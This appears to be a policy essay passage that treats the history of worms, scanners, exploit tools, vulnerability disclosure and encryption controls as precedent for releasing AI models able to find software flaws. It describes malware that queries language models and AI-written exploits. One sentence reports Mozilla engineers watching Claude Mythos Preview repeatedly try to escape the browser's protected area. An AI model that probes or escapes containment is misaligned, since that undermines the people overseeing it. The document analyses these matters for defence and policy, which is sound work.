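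Kephart and colleagues warned in the 1990s that viruses might spread orders of magnitude faster once mail programs could open and send attachments automatically. Virus writers soon came close to achieving this. According to an industry survey, monthly infections per 1,000 PCs rose from 10 in January and February 1996 to 91 in the same months of 2000.

On 4 May 2000 millions of people received an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". The attachment was a program, but it looked like a text file because Windows hid the end of its name by default. Anyone who opened it lost files and sent a copy to everybody in their Outlook address book. The British Parliament and many large companies shut down their email. Antivirus companies issued signatures within hours, but by then the program had spread around the world. Police in the Philippines identified the author, but prosecutors dropped the case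 because the country had no law against what he had done.

ILOVEYOU spread only when people opened it, so it was not strictly a worm by Spafford's definition. More careful users could in principle have stopped it, but caution was a weak defence because the message came from somebody they knew and its real nature was hidden. About a month later, Microsoft released an update that made Outlook block such attachments.

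### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT

The first worm to cause widespread disruption on the internet appeared in 1988, when the network connected only about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research centres. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread through flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. It destroyed no data, but it infected the same machines repeatedly, until many were too busy running copies of it to do anything else. It infected an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 computers, or 5 to 10 percent of the internet.

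Experts at several universities captured copies of the worm and analysed them overnight. A group at Berkeley published the first steps for halting it less than 12 hours after its discovery, and patches followed that evening. After two days most sites were free of it. People shared the fixes by phone, by email and through what *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) called the "old boy network" of Unix experts. This worked because the experts were few and knew one another. But some sites had disconnected from the network for safety, which cut them off from the instructions.

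The General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, found that nobody was responsible for the security of the internet as a whole. Its 1989 report, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management*, describes problems in alerting sites, coordinating the response and distributing fixes. By then, the US defence research agency DARPA had set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University as a central contact for internet users' security concerns, according to *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. Many countries later founded similar teams.

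CERT made it easier to spread warnings but couldn't make anyone act on them. GAO reported that soon after the worm, intruders broke into more computers through a known flaw. In one case, the supplier had issued a patch but nobody had installed it.

Software makers were also slow to learn. One flaw Morris used was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more input than it has room for and the excess overwrites other parts of memory. In 2003, Spafford pointed out that people had found hundreds more in the 15 years since Morris's worm. The fastest worm in history exploited one of them.

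### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, and a smaller version that came with many other products, so some owners didn't know they had the software. A researcher had found the flaw that Slammer used in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Anyone who had installed the patch in the following six months was safe.

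The Slammer worm infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated from traffic on several networks that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses and thought the true number was higher. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, spread more slowly, doubling every 37 minutes.

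A worm must double about 16 times to spread from one machine to 75,000. At Code Red's speed, that takes ten hours, long enough for experts to study the worm and warn people. At Slammer's initial speed, it takes less than two and a half minutes. Slammer's actual spread took somewhat longer because its own traffic clogged the networks.

Slammer spread much faster than people could respond. In the epidemic model, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. To keep the worm below the epidemic threshold by cleanup alone, administrators would have had to disconnect each infected machine within 12 seconds on average, when it was early Saturday morning in Europe and late Friday night in California.

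Administrators did react quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the type of traffic carrying the worm. This was unusually easy because Slammer used a channel that few important services needed. A worm that used the same channel as ordinary web pages would have forced administrators to either let it through or cut off the web. But the blocks relieved only the congestion. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), the researchers' fuller account, notes that even the earliest blocks went up long after the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine.

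Patching instead protects a machine before the worm arrives. If owners patch a share *P* of the vulnerable machines, the infection rate falls from *b* to *b*(1 − *P*), and the worm can spread only if this is still greater than the cure rate, *d*. If cleaning an infected machine takes an hour, Slammer's infection rate was about 300 times the cure rate. To stop it, owners would have had to patch all but about one in 300 of the machines still vulnerable that morning, which is more than any appeal to millions of separate owners achieves.

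Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disabled some Bank of America cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Moore and colleagues thought the effects would have been far worse if the worm had carried a malicious payload or attacked more popular software. They concluded that defences against worms would have to be automatic.

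### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had already begun to take security more seriously. After Code Red and another worm, Nimda, struck in 2001, the consulting firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent a memo to all staff telling them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The company then stopped most work on new versions of Windows for about two months while thousands of developers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

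The memo could not fix software that customers already had. Slammer appeared a year later, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm infected Windows PCs less than four weeks after Microsoft released a patch against it. That October, Microsoft began releasing most patches on a fixed monthly date so that companies could plan when to test and install them.

The most important change for home users was Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a free update released in August 2004. By default, it turned on a firewall that blocked unsolicited incoming connections like those Slammer and Blaster had used to spread. The update also urged users to turn on automatic updates, and later versions of Windows made them hard to refuse. Security fixes could now reach most home PCs without their owners doing anything.

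After this, a new PC was no longer exposed to every worm on the internet, but worms still spread. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008, mostly those whose owners had not installed a patch released a few weeks before the worm appeared.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan rightly present this history as a success for resilience. Experience taught administrators to filter traffic and keep backups, experts to share warnings through teams such as CERT, and some users to be wary of attachments. But only the software's maker could change its default settings, and Microsoft often waited until the damage was hurting its own business. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but it was off by default. Word macros are a worse example, since Microsoft began blocking them by default in files from the internet only in 2022, some 27 years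 after the Concept virus.

Microsoft had reasons to delay these changes. A firewall can stop a game or a printer from working, and many businesses depended on macros. Licences generally denied that the maker was liable, so the affected customers bore most of the losses from insecure software. Microsoft made the changes once large customers could credibly threaten to buy from someone else.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

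On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting the files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries, using an attack tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The worm stopped spreading within hours because Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered a web address he had found in its code, which turned out to act as an off switch.

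Most home PCs that updated themselves were safe from the WannaCry worm, but it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office. The health service estimated that it had to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Most of its infected computers ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Inspectors had assessed the cyber security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

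Neglect was part of the reason, but hospitals also can't let every machine update itself, because an update may stop a scanner or laboratory system from working, and the manufacturer may not support the new version. Each patch needs testing first, and many hospitals have nobody to do it. Hospital computers also have to accept connections from one another to share files, and a firewall that allows this offers less protection.

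On 27 June 2017, attackers used automatic updates to spread the NotPetya malware. They had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, so the first victims were customers who installed its updates promptly. Inside each company's network, NotPetya spread through the flaw that WannaCry had used. It also spread with passwords stolen from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could bring down patched ones.

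The NotPetya worm looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It could rebuild its network quickly only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one server that held an intact copy of essential data. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion and blamed the Russian military.

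Both attacks came almost 15 years after Slammer. By then the patch existed, along with the means to deliver it and the knowledge of what would happen without it. The organisations that suffered most either could not install patches easily or trusted a supplier with poor security.

### Malware that uses language models

Some malware now sends requests to a language model while it runs. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported a program that used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write commands for searching a victim's computer. The team linked the program to Russian military intelligence. In November 2025 Google described an experimental program that used Google's closed model, Gemini, to rewrite the program's code so that scanners would not recognise it. Google judged that this program could not yet break into a network, and disabled the accounts connected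 with it.

The developer of an open model cannot stop an attacker by disabling an account. In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its attack code as it ran. It was a prototype built by researchers at New York University and harmed nobody, but it showed that such a program can work without any AI company's cooperation. Most victims' computers are not powerful enough to run the model, so an attacker would probably run it on a server elsewhere, and defenders can look for the connection to that server and block it.

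AI may matter more for writing malware in the first place. In January 2026 Check Point, another security company, described VoidLink, an elaborate set of tools for attacking Linux servers. Check Point concluded from the developer's planning files that one person had built it, mostly with an AI coding assistant, and had a working version within about a week, though it looked like the work of a well-funded team. Once finished, such a program has fixed code, so a scanner can recognise it like any other malware.

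Malware that differs in every copy is harder for scanners to detect, because a signature taken from one copy may not match the next. As early as 1984, Cohen described a virus that inserted random statements into each copy of itself, and proved that no program can always tell whether two such copies are equivalent. By 1992 virus writers could disguise their work with a ready-made tool called the Mutation Engine. Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious programs in a sealed-off test environment, which exposes the disguised code, and by watching for behaviour typical of viruses. A language model can vary code more deeply than those tools could, but ransomware still has to encrypt many files, which a monitoring program can detect and stop. This monitoring causes more false alarms, since backup programs also change many files quickly.

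Constant variation can even make malware easier to detect. Windows warns users about programs that few other people have run, and a program that is different on every machine is always new. Similarly, Graham found that when spammers misspelled a word to escape his filter, the message became easier to catch. Organisations can go further and let only approved programs run, which blocks unfamiliar code however it is written. This is practical for a cash machine or a hospital device with a few fixed tasks, but much less so for a programmer's laptop.

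Other defences don't depend on recognising the malware. Limiting what each user and machine can reach slows its spread, and offline backups let a victim recover without paying a ransom. Patching a flaw stops every variant of a worm that depends on it, including variants nobody has seen. But the software's maker has to know about the flaw first, and attackers may use AI systems to find many flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about.

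## Publicly released hacking tools

Attackers and defenders were using software to search for flaws long before AI models could help them. Many of these tools are free, and an intruder can find a way into a network with the same program its administrator uses to check it. This makes the release of such tools the closest precedent for publishing a capable AI model. In both cases the publisher gives everyone an ability at once and cannot control what they use it for.

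### The release of SATAN

Dan Farmer became interested in security as a student, when the Morris worm hit his university. He wrote a free program called COPS that checked a Unix computer for weaknesses from the inside. He worked for CERT and then moved to Sun Microsystems, where he studied how intruders get in from outside. *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) includes his account of breaking into the workstations of Sun's chief executive and 49 of its 50 vice presidents one winter, with their permission; the remaining vice president had apparently switched the machine off.

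Farmer and Wietse Venema, a Dutch programmer, described such methods in *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It* (1993) because they thought administrators often knew about only the most trivial attacks. They then wrote a program to do the checking, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN), and released it free on the internet on 5 April 1995.

A SATAN user entered the address of a computer or network in a web browser and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. A light scan listed the machines and some of the services they offered. A normal scan connected to services such as email and file transfer to work out what software was running and where it might be weak. A heavy scan also looked for particular mistakes, such as a public folder that anyone could write to. SATAN then listed the problems, with a tutorial on how to fix each one, but did not break in.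 *What SATAN Is* (1995), posted a month before the release, stressed that the problems were well known and that intruders had long exploited them.

Many newspapers expected the release of SATAN to be a disaster. The Oakland Tribune compared it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses", and the San Jose Mercury compared it to rocket launchers, according to *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection that SATAN's developers included with the program. In Britain, The Independent wrote on the day of the release that SATAN would put enormous power into the hands of malicious hackers.

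Government-funded security teams were calmer. The CERT Coordination Center (1995) was able to publish advice before the release because Farmer and Venema had given it a test version. It agreed that the flaws were not new, but thought that an easy tool for finding them would increase the threat to sites that had not fixed them. It also expected people to modify SATAN, perhaps adding code that broke into the machines it found. In *A Look at SATAN*, written for the US Department of Energy's security team, Fisher (1995) said that a system's safety would depend on who scanned it first. Most of the problems were easy to fix, but a few had no satisfactory solution yet. Within two days of the release, his team was offering a free program called Courtney that warned administrators when somebody scanned their systems with SATAN.

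Farmer and Venema could have given SATAN only to trusted administrators. In *Philosophical Musings*, another page of the program's documentation, they argued that earlier attempts to restrict security tools had only made things worse, because intruders got the tools anyway while arbitrary rules denied them to people with a legitimate need. Farmer's new employer, Silicon Graphics, offered to let him release SATAN to its customers, turn it into a product or drop it, but he left the company instead.

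But SATAN's developers did not think that every tool should be public. They were willing to publish a tool that found security holes, but not one that exploited them. They also had more intrusive tools, and *What SATAN Is* says that giving those to the world was not their goal.

### Whether SATAN did any harm

Christopher Klaus, who had written a rival scanner, joked on a mailing list on 7 April that the internet had survived the hordes armed with SATAN. The tool had been out for only two days, which was too soon to judge its effects. Bicknell (1995), in *Re: SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, agreed that the press had exaggerated but disputed Klaus's reasoning.

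The CERT Coordination Center received 2,341 incident reports in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a rise of 3 percent, compared with 75 percent the year before. It attributed the slowdown to changes in how incidents were reported and counted. Newer response teams were taking some of the reports, experienced sites were dealing with repeat incidents themselves, and CERT was getting better at recognising several reports as one large incident.

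However, CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (July 1995) reported a large increase in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, and said that programs to automate them had become widespread. The summary did not mention SATAN, which could not carry out these attacks, but SATAN did look for weaknesses in NFS, so intruders could have used it to pick targets.

Farmer found that many administrators had not acted on the warnings. In late 1996 he scanned 1,734 computers belonging to banks, credit unions, newspapers, US federal agencies and sex sites. *Conclusions and Recommendations* (Farmer, 1996) reports that about 65 percent appeared to have significant security problems, and that 31 percent were open to almost any intruder. In a random sample of 469 other computers, 33 percent appeared to have significant problems. Farmer gave these figures as upper limits because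 he had not tried to break in to confirm them. He thought the prominent sites did worse because they ran more services on each machine, and concluded that their owners lacked the resources and expertise to secure the machines.

These sites were still easy to attack 20 months after SATAN's release, so successful adaptation cannot be the main reason disaster did not follow. A better explanation is that attackers had little to gain. Most of the sites were advertisements, and someone who broke into a bank's website could not steal money through it. Farmer thought intruders had so far been fairly benign, and feared this would change as money moved online.

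### Tools that carry out the attack

In 2003 the security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to take control of a computer. Farmer and Venema had deliberately left such programs out of their own tool. A user chooses an exploit, a target and what the exploit should do once it gets in. Companies use Metasploit to test their defences, though criminals can use the same exploits. A demonstration can persuade a manager who has ignored a list of missing patches to install them.

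Microsoft released a patch for BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows, in May 2019, and Metasploit's developers published an exploit for it on 6 September. From that date, Microsoft saw crashes of the affected service rise from about 10 to 100 a day, probably because the exploit was unreliable. By November, criminals were using the exploit to install programs that mined cryptocurrency. The feared worldwide worm did not appear, but the exploit's release exposed people who had not installed the four-month-old patch to attackers who could not have written an exploit themselves.

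*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) had found the same pattern in CERT's records of three flaws from the 1990s. One was in phf, a staff-directory search program supplied with popular web servers. A researcher disclosed the flaw on 5 February 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. In June, somebody published a script that automated the attack. Reported intrusions rose sharply only in August and continued until November 1998. In all three cases, a patch had been available for at least a month before the reported intrusions.

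Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation set off waves of intrusions more than disclosure did. They also found that installing patches would have prevented almost all the reported intrusions. They picked the three flaws with the most incidents, so the study can't show how often a published script leads to a wave, and it missed victims who never reported an intrusion. Still, it gives a reason to worry about AI models that write exploits. In the 1990s, months could pass between the description of a flaw and a script that anyone could run, and a model that writes the script on request can remove most of that delay.

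### When to publish a flaw

Farmer's argument with his critics was part of a longer dispute about what someone who finds a software flaw should do. One option is to tell only the maker and keep quiet until a patch exists, however long that takes. This hides the flaw from attackers who have not found it themselves, but a maker under no pressure may leave it unfixed for years. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once so that users can protect themselves and the maker has to act, but attackers learn about the flaw at the same time.

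Most professional researchers now use a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication. CERT adopted a default of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team founded in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. Since 2021, if the maker meets the deadline, Project Zero has normally waited another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

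Publishing a flaw makes companies patch it faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that a software maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Deadlines may help too. In 2021 software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported, down from about 80 days in 2018, but there was no comparison group to show that the deadline was the cause.

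Publication also helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. A Temple University course summary of closely related research adds that the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers concentrated their activity earlier in a flaw's life and lost interest sooner.

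Releasing a working exploit before the patch is harder to justify. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, early release gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix the flaws more urgently. Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in the subject.

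These findings are compatible because embarrassment can make a company write a patch for its program, but it has much less effect on the thousands of customers who each have to install it.

Coordinated disclosure also works only for one flaw at a time, because it depends on the finder knowing whom to warn. The publisher of a model that can find flaws in almost any software does not know which ones its users will find. The nearest equivalent is to let defenders use the model first, much as Farmer and Venema let CERT examine SATAN.

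### How defenders absorbed fuzzers

A fuzzer is a program that looks for flaws in other software by feeding it unexpected input. To test a program that opens pictures, for example, a fuzzer can start with a normal picture file, change a few bytes at random and see whether the program crashes. It repeats this thousands of times a second. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each file reaches, and make further changes to the files that reach new parts. A crash often means that the program has mishandled its memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

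Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin reported in 1990 that random input could crash between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tested. In 2016, Google launched a free service called OSS-Fuzz in response to Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software that protected a large share of the world's websites. The service continuously runs fuzzers, tools that automate this kind of test, on important open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

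In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue that society has already adapted to superhuman bug finders. Fuzzers have long searched for bugs on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders still gained more than attackers because they had the same tools, funded much of their development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models improve on these tools, but doubt that the improvement justifies extraordinary restrictions.

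OSS-Fuzz supports their argument, and it also shows how much the defenders' advantage depended on how the service was organised. Google pays for the computers, and the service sends its findings privately to each project's maintainers, normally 90 days before making them public. Attackers can run the same fuzzers, but they don't get early access to the service's findings.

There are also two reasons to expect AI models to be harder to absorb than fuzzers. First, a fuzzer needs a clear signal, such as a crash. A hospital website that shows one patient another patient's records does not crash, so an ordinary fuzzer will miss the mistake, whereas a language model can read the code and work out who is supposed to see what. Second, fuzzers leave the attacker with a lot to do. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a crash is not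 necessarily useful to an attacker, and that turning it into a reliable attack on a well-defended device has remained expensive specialist work. In 2024 one broker was offering $5 million to $7 million for a method, unknown to Apple, of breaking into an iPhone. The shortage of people who could do this work protected many users of flawed software, but Claude Mythos Preview's 181 working attacks on Firefox suggest that this protection may not last.

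The defenders' better access may also matter less than it did. Testing software thoroughly with a fuzzer usually requires a harness, a small program that feeds input to the right part of the code, and the software's own developers could write one most easily. Language models can now write harnesses for unfamiliar code. In 2024 Google reported that harnesses written this way had found 26 more vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including one in the widely used OpenSSL library that had probably been there for two decades. Attackers can do the same, since they can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers. But only the maintainers can put a fix into the official version, and they also have the tests to check that it doesn't break anything.

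### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. Companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the Linux Foundation, could use the model to find and repair flaws before others had anything like it. Farmer and Venema would have predicted that intruders would get it anyway. Intruders would almost inevitably get a program on a public server, but Anthropic could keep the model's weights on its own computers. The head start lasts only until somebody publishes a comparable model, which Kapoor and Narayanan expect to take months. They call Glasswing important but insufficient on its own.

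The other objection to restricting SATAN, that any list of trusted users is arbitrary, applies better here. OpenAI has tried to let in more people through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026 and checks users' identities. In April, the programme was expanding to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Pesoli and colleagues prefer this approach, partly because outsiders cannot judge how many of a model's reports are false if only a small group can use it.

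A capable defender can use AI models to find and fix many bugs, as Mozilla did with its Firefox browser. In early 2026 Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, examined nearly 6,000 files of Firefox's code over two weeks. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of them serious. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 bugs for version 150 of the browser, 180 of them serious, and in April it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. It could handle so many because it connected the model to an existing system that removed duplicates, tracked bugs, checked patches and prepared releases. Its engineers also saw the model repeatedly try to get out of the browser's protected area by a route that an earlier redesign had closed, which showed that the redesign still worked as a defence.

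### Repair as the bottleneck

Pesoli and colleagues, two of whom work for the security company Bynario, argue that models have made finding flaws cheap enough for the limit to move elsewhere. They divide the cost of dealing with flaws into five parts:

*C*(total) = *C*(generate) + *C*(validate) + *C*(impact) + *C*(repair) + *C*(triage)

The first cost is that of finding possible flaws. The others are for checking that the flaws are real, establishing how much harm they could do, preparing a fix with tests, and reviewing and releasing it. Models have most clearly reduced the first cost. In one search of the OpenBSD operating system, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and got several dozen findings. That is at most $833 per finding if there were 24, or $417 if there were 48. The run that found the most famous flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have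 known in advance which run would find it.

The Firefox reports illustrate the second cost. Someone had to check about five reports for each real vulnerability. If each check took half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 would have cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues assumed these hours and wages because neither company published the real ones. The figures also come from successful projects at well-funded organisations, which have more reason to publish than organisations whose models produced mostly false alarms.

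A volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings has no budget for checking vulnerability reports. If the volunteer has five hours a week, each report takes an hour to check, and only one in five is real, finding one real vulnerability takes the whole week and leaves no time to fix it. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices, announced that they would stop paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving a large number of worthless reports written with AI.

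Publishing the weights of a capable model would let such volunteers search their own code without paying for access, but it would not give them more time, and many more strangers could send them reports. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want companies that depend on free software to run the models, check the results themselves and send the maintainers a tested fix. They suggest judging these efforts by the number of accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time, not the number of flaws found.

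### Installing fixes in time

After a fix comes out, users still have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Attackers can use the fix to find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Pesoli and colleagues cite data from the security company VulnCheck on 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025. For about 29 percent, the attacks began on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue.

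How quickly a fix spreads depends partly on who runs the software. A hosting company can update the software behind thousands of websites at once. When each owner has to install the fix separately, some machines stay vulnerable for years, as the long run of intrusions through phf showed. Even if defenders using AI find a flaw before any attacker does, the discovery protects only those who install the fix in time.

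### Who can use the tools

Whether a defender benefits from a bug finder depends on three abilities, and few organisations have them all:

| Defender | Find flaws | Write a fix | Get it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large browser maker | Yes | Yes | Yes, through automatic updates |
| Volunteer software project | With access to a model | Slowly | Depends on those who use its code |
| School or hospital | Rarely | Usually needs the supplier | Often only after testing |
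| Owner of an unsupported device | No | No | No fix exists |

Better bug finding can even add to a hospital's workload. Suppose its staff can test and install 20 updates a month. If suppliers using AI begin to issue 30, the backlog grows by 10 a month and reaches 120 after a year, and attackers may learn where to look from each update still waiting to be installed. The hospital could install the most urgent updates first, but it would need someone who can identify them.

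Kapoor and Narayanan propose AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for finding flaws in systems outside the technology industry. The tests would help administrators who don't know what is wrong, as SATAN was meant to. But Farmer's survey suggests many organisations also need someone to make the repairs. He proposed paying outside specialists to monitor and patch their systems, though he thought the only real long-term solution was for makers to sell software that was secure from the start.

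Neither remedy helps the owner of a device whose maker has stopped supporting it. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were taking over old home routers that no longer received updates, and advised owners to replace them. The criminals sold access to the routers to people who wanted to hide where their internet traffic came from, so an owner could use a hijacked router for years without noticing.

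## Consumer encryption

Encryption turns a message into text that only somebody with the right key can read. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the government spent most of the 1990s trying to restrict it before largely giving up in 2000. Programmers who wrote encryption software in those years had a harder time than Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, who needed nobody's permission to release SATAN even though intruders could use it. People who favour open AI models like the encryption precedent because officials predicted disaster, but investigators found ways to cope.

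### What officials feared

Two people once had to share a key by some safe route before they could exchange secret messages. Governments sent couriers with satchels handcuffed to their wrists, according to *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (Zimmermann, 1993), a programmer's statement to a committee of Congress. Public-key encryption, which mathematicians worked out in the 1970s, made the couriers unnecessary. Each user has two matching keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the secret key unlocks it.

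RSA is the best-known system of this kind. In a toy version, Ann's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and her secret key is 7. To send her the number 4, Bob raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends her the remainder, 31. Ann raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret key. Real keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can split those in a reasonable time. The DKIM signatures on email also use such a pair of keys, but the sender's server signs with the secret key and the recipient's server checks the signature with the public one.

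Police and spies had long relied on listening in. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told senators that uncrackable encryption would "devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". *Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997) mentions a man who had plotted to blow up 11 airliners and kept encrypted files about the plot on his laptop. But Freeh's numbers were small, with encryption frustrating the FBI's court-approved surveillance 12 times in 1996, up from 5 the year before. Over three years, the number of computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140, or 7 percent of the cases with electronic evidence.

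Freeh agreed that businesses needed encryption and did not want to ban it. He wanted "key recovery", in which a trusted company or agency holds a spare key that the police can obtain through legal process. He accepted that some criminals would use other products, but thought that if key recovery became the standard, police with a warrant could still access most communications.

### PGP and the export rules

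Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Somebody posted it on the Usenet message boards in June 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. Exporting such software without a licence carried a maximum of 51 months in prison, according to The Independent. The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

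Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, testified that export controls on encryption could not work. He had based PGP on published research, and people in other countries were already doing the same. Americans could import foreign encryption software but could not export their own. He admitted that encryption could help criminals hide what they were doing, but human rights groups such as Amnesty International were using PGP to protect people overseas.

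Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 and gave no reason. Zimmermann's lawyer suggested that the government might have feared losing in court, since a judge could have ruled that posting software on an American site was not an export or that the law was unconstitutional (Dubois, 1996). He warned that exporting encryption was still illegal. But the rules did not cover printed books, so volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of pages of PGP's code and turned them back into a working program.

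The controls affected companies more than hobbyists. A company that wanted to sell one product worldwide had to weaken its encryption or apply for a licence, and for years officials readily approved only short keys, often of 40 bits. Zimmermann told Congress about a researcher's design for a $1 million machine that could try every 56-bit key in seven hours. At the same speed, it would try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in less than half a second, because there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a cheaper machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

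In 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the export rules, researchers found that many browsers and websites still supported the weak encryption those rules had required. An attacker could trick them into using it, so the rules were still making the public less secure.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government offered companies strong encryption that they could export, provided the government could unlock it. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that the plan began after AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would buy it, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a replacement, the Clipper chip, and persuaded AT&T to use it.

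Each call had its own temporary key. When the call began, the chip sent a block of 128 bits, made up of its serial number (32 bits), the call's key in encrypted form (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number for detecting errors. It scrambled the whole block with another key that all the chips shared. Police who wanted to listen would then do the following:

1. Record the call and unscramble the block to read the serial number.
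2. Take the serial number to two agencies, each of which held half the information needed to reconstruct that chip's own key.
3. Combine the two halves, recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

To stop people from leaving the block out, the chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a valid one. But it didn't have the caller's serial number or chip key, so it could test only the checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze realised that a user could have a computer try random blocks until one passed. The two people would then have a strongly encrypted connection, and the police would find random data in place of the key.

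He found the flaw in 1994 by experimenting with a related device that the NSA had given him, with permission to publish his results. The New York Times put the story on its front page. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology met its basic purpose and pointed out that nobody had to use it.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his discovery. Criminals had little reason to buy a device that the government had announced it could tap, and a database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies. The chip also made products more expensive, while software could encrypt messages for almost nothing. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, and each unit cost more than $1,000.

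### How the restrictions ended

Court rulings did less to end the restrictions than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which credits both the courts and executive action. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a student at Berkeley and wanted to post it online, which required a government licence. A federal judge ruled in his favour in August 1997, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The appeals judges considered the licensing rules a form of censorship before publication. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* reports that, in the judges' opinion, cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

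Less than five months later, in September 1999, an order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing could settle the matter. In April 2000 another appeals court found that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers source code, but by then the main restrictions were gone.

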